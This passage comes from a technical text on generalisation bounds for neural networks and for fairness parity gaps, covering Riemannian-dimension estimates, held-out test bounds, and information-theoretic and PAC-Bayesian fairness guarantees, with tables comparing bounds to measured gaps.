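This resembles the one-scale covering bound. If the prior $\pi$ is uniform on a cover, every ball contains at least one of the cover's $N(\varepsilon)$ members, so the logarithm is at most $\log N(\varepsilon)$. The bound is smaller for functions in regions where the prior puts more mass. It is one-sided, so the reversed sample does not contradict it.

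For neural networks, Li and Xu bound this logarithm by a quantity they call the Riemannian dimension. Each layer contributes roughly the sum of its input and output widths, multiplied by the number of directions its inputs noticeably occupy. In their widest MNIST network, with 4,096 units per layer, the inputs of the last six layers occupied only 12 to 22 directions each.

The table compares $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d is either the VC dimension or the Riemannian dimension, with the finite-class bound for 16-bit weights. The first two columns of bounds omit constant factors.

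| Network and data | Weights | Measured gap | VC dimension | Riemannian dimension | Counting 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, MNIST | 6.0 million | 0.021 | 124 | 33 | 23 |
| Width 4,096, MNIST | 115 million | 0.021 | 596 | 28 | 103 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 0.075 | 37 | 13 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 0.058 | 233 | 7.2 | 14 |

All the bounds are vacuous. For the smaller network in each pair, counting bits gives a tighter bound than the Riemannian dimension. Only the Riemannian dimension has the right trend, falling as the networks grow while the other two measures rise. The values are also estimates rather than guaranteed bounds, because Li and Xu replaced one set of constants with products of spectral norms, which need not be upper limits, and because computing the bound from the training data alone requires a condition that they leave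 as an open problem.

### Held-out tests

A test on fresh data avoids these problems because a finished network is a single fixed function. The earlier bounds for 10,000 people, 0.0136 for an error rate and 0.062 for a parity gap with 500 younger applicants, hold however many weights the network has. The FARE and FRG certificates rely on fresh data for the same reason.

Training cannot use the test data, and the test set becomes less reliable if its results influence later choices. If the thousand networks tested were all fixed beforehand, the union bound raises 0.0136 only to 0.023. For adaptive choices, Zamani and colleagues instead add up the information that each step reveals about the data, given all earlier steps. If a developer asks 100 yes-or-no questions of the test set, each answer reveals at most $\log 2$ nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), so the total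 is at most about 69 nats. The expected gap of the model finally chosen is then at most $\sqrt{69/20{,}000}=0.059$.

A held-out test does not explain why a network generalises, and it loses its validity if it is used to guide training, but neither limitation matters when deciding whether to release one particular encoder.

### Information-theoretic bounds for parity gaps

Laakom and colleagues bound how much a parity gap changes between training data and new data, using the mutual information $I$ between the trained model and the records and groups of the people in the training set. In its simplest form, with group sizes held fixed, their bound on the expected change is

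$$\sqrt{\frac n2}\,\Big(\frac1{n_0+2}+\frac1{n_1+2}\Big)\sqrt I.$$

For 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants, this bound equals $0.148\sqrt I$, which is vacuous once $I$ reaches 46 nats, about as much information as two 32-bit numbers can hold. Part of the looseness is avoidable, because the bound assumes each person can change both groups' averages. With fixed groups, a member of group $s$ changes only that group's average, by at most $1/n_s$, and McDiarmid's argument then gives $0.032\sqrt I$. Both versions hold only on average over training sets, so neither gives a guarantee for a particular model. The "new data" in the definition are also a fresh sample of the same size, whose gap tends to exceed the population gap, as in Padala and Gujar's batches.

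The information in a network's weights is hard to estimate and may be infinite. Laakom and colleagues therefore group people into pairs and toss a coin to choose which member of each pair enters the training set. Their final bound uses only the information about a single coin toss contained in the difference between two measured parity gaps. They report that, on COMPAS, this bound captured the observed overfitting for all methods tested and increased with it.

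However, the theorem as stated cannot be correct for large subsets of the training data. One coin carries at most $\log2$ nats, so if the subset is the whole training set of 10,000 people, split into two equal groups, the bound would be at most 0.047 for every learning method. But a classifier that memorises the sample, like the head described earlier, can have a parity gap of 1 on the training data and 0 on new people. The agreement on COMPAS is therefore evidence that the measure tracks overfitting in ordinary training, but not a guarantee.

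The bound is smallest when the groups are equal in size, so Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of each training batch from each group. On COMPAS with gender and 2,500 training examples, the test gap fell from 0.026 to 0.003 for one fairness technique and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. For a third, it fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. The theorem does not explain these gains, since balanced batches reuse members of the smaller group without adding new ones.

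Limiting how much a model reveals about the groups is not enough to give a useful accuracy bound either. Zamani and colleagues show that the resulting bound still includes a term for the uncertainty about the label that remains when the group is known. If the label is a fair coin flip independent of the group, this term alone makes the bound 0.59, however large the sample is.

### PAC-Bayesian bounds for parity gaps

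Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, apply a PAC-Bayesian bound in each group and subtract the lower limit for one group from the upper limit for the other. Their bound is tighter than the square-root formula when rates are near 0 or 1. For example, if nobody in the sample is rejected and the divergence and confidence terms, divided by $n$, add up to 0.01, their upper limit on the rejection rate is 0.01, while the square-root formula gives 0.07.

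This bounds the parity gap of a randomised classifier, but that gap can hide unfairness. If one classifier approves all older applicants and no younger ones, and another does the reverse, choosing between them by a coin toss gives a gap of 0, although each has a gap of 1. Bastian and colleagues therefore also consider a deterministic weighted vote. If one voter has weight 0.9, the others cannot outvote it. When a randomly drawn voter rejects half of a group, the vote rejects between 44% and 56% of it. If the largest weight is 0.6 and the other two are 0.2 each, the range widens to 17% to 83%. The bound is therefore good only when the weights make close votes impossible.

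They trained such votes by minimising a combination of the bounds on risk and unfairness. The voters are decision stumps, which compare one feature with a threshold. The table shows the results for demographic parity.

| Dataset and attribute | People | Bound on the gap | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 48,842 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Adult, race | 48,842 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| COMPAS, gender | 5,278 | 0.242 | 0.149 |
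| COMPAS, race | 5,278 | 0.271 | 0.170 |
| German Credit, gender | 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| German Credit, age | 1,000 | 0.192 | 0.039 |
| MEPS (medical visits), gender | 15,839 | 0.398 | 0.045 |
| MEPS (medical visits), race | 15,839 | 0.389 | 0.063 |

None of these bounds is vacuous, but the models are very simple. On German Credit, the vote's test error is 29.4%, while approving everyone gives about 30%. On both German Credit and Adult with race, the deterministic and randomised classifiers have identical test errors and gaps, as we would expect if almost all the weight is on one stump.

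The finite-class bound is already small for a single stump. Ten thresholds per feature and two directions give 120 stumps on Adult's six features and 820 on MEPS's 41. With $\delta=0.05$ and 80% of the people used for training, the direct bound on the error of the gender gap is 0.022 on Adult and 0.041 on MEPS. Bastian and colleagues, who did not test neural networks, attribute the loose result on MEPS to the difficulty of adjusting the vote's weights with so many features.
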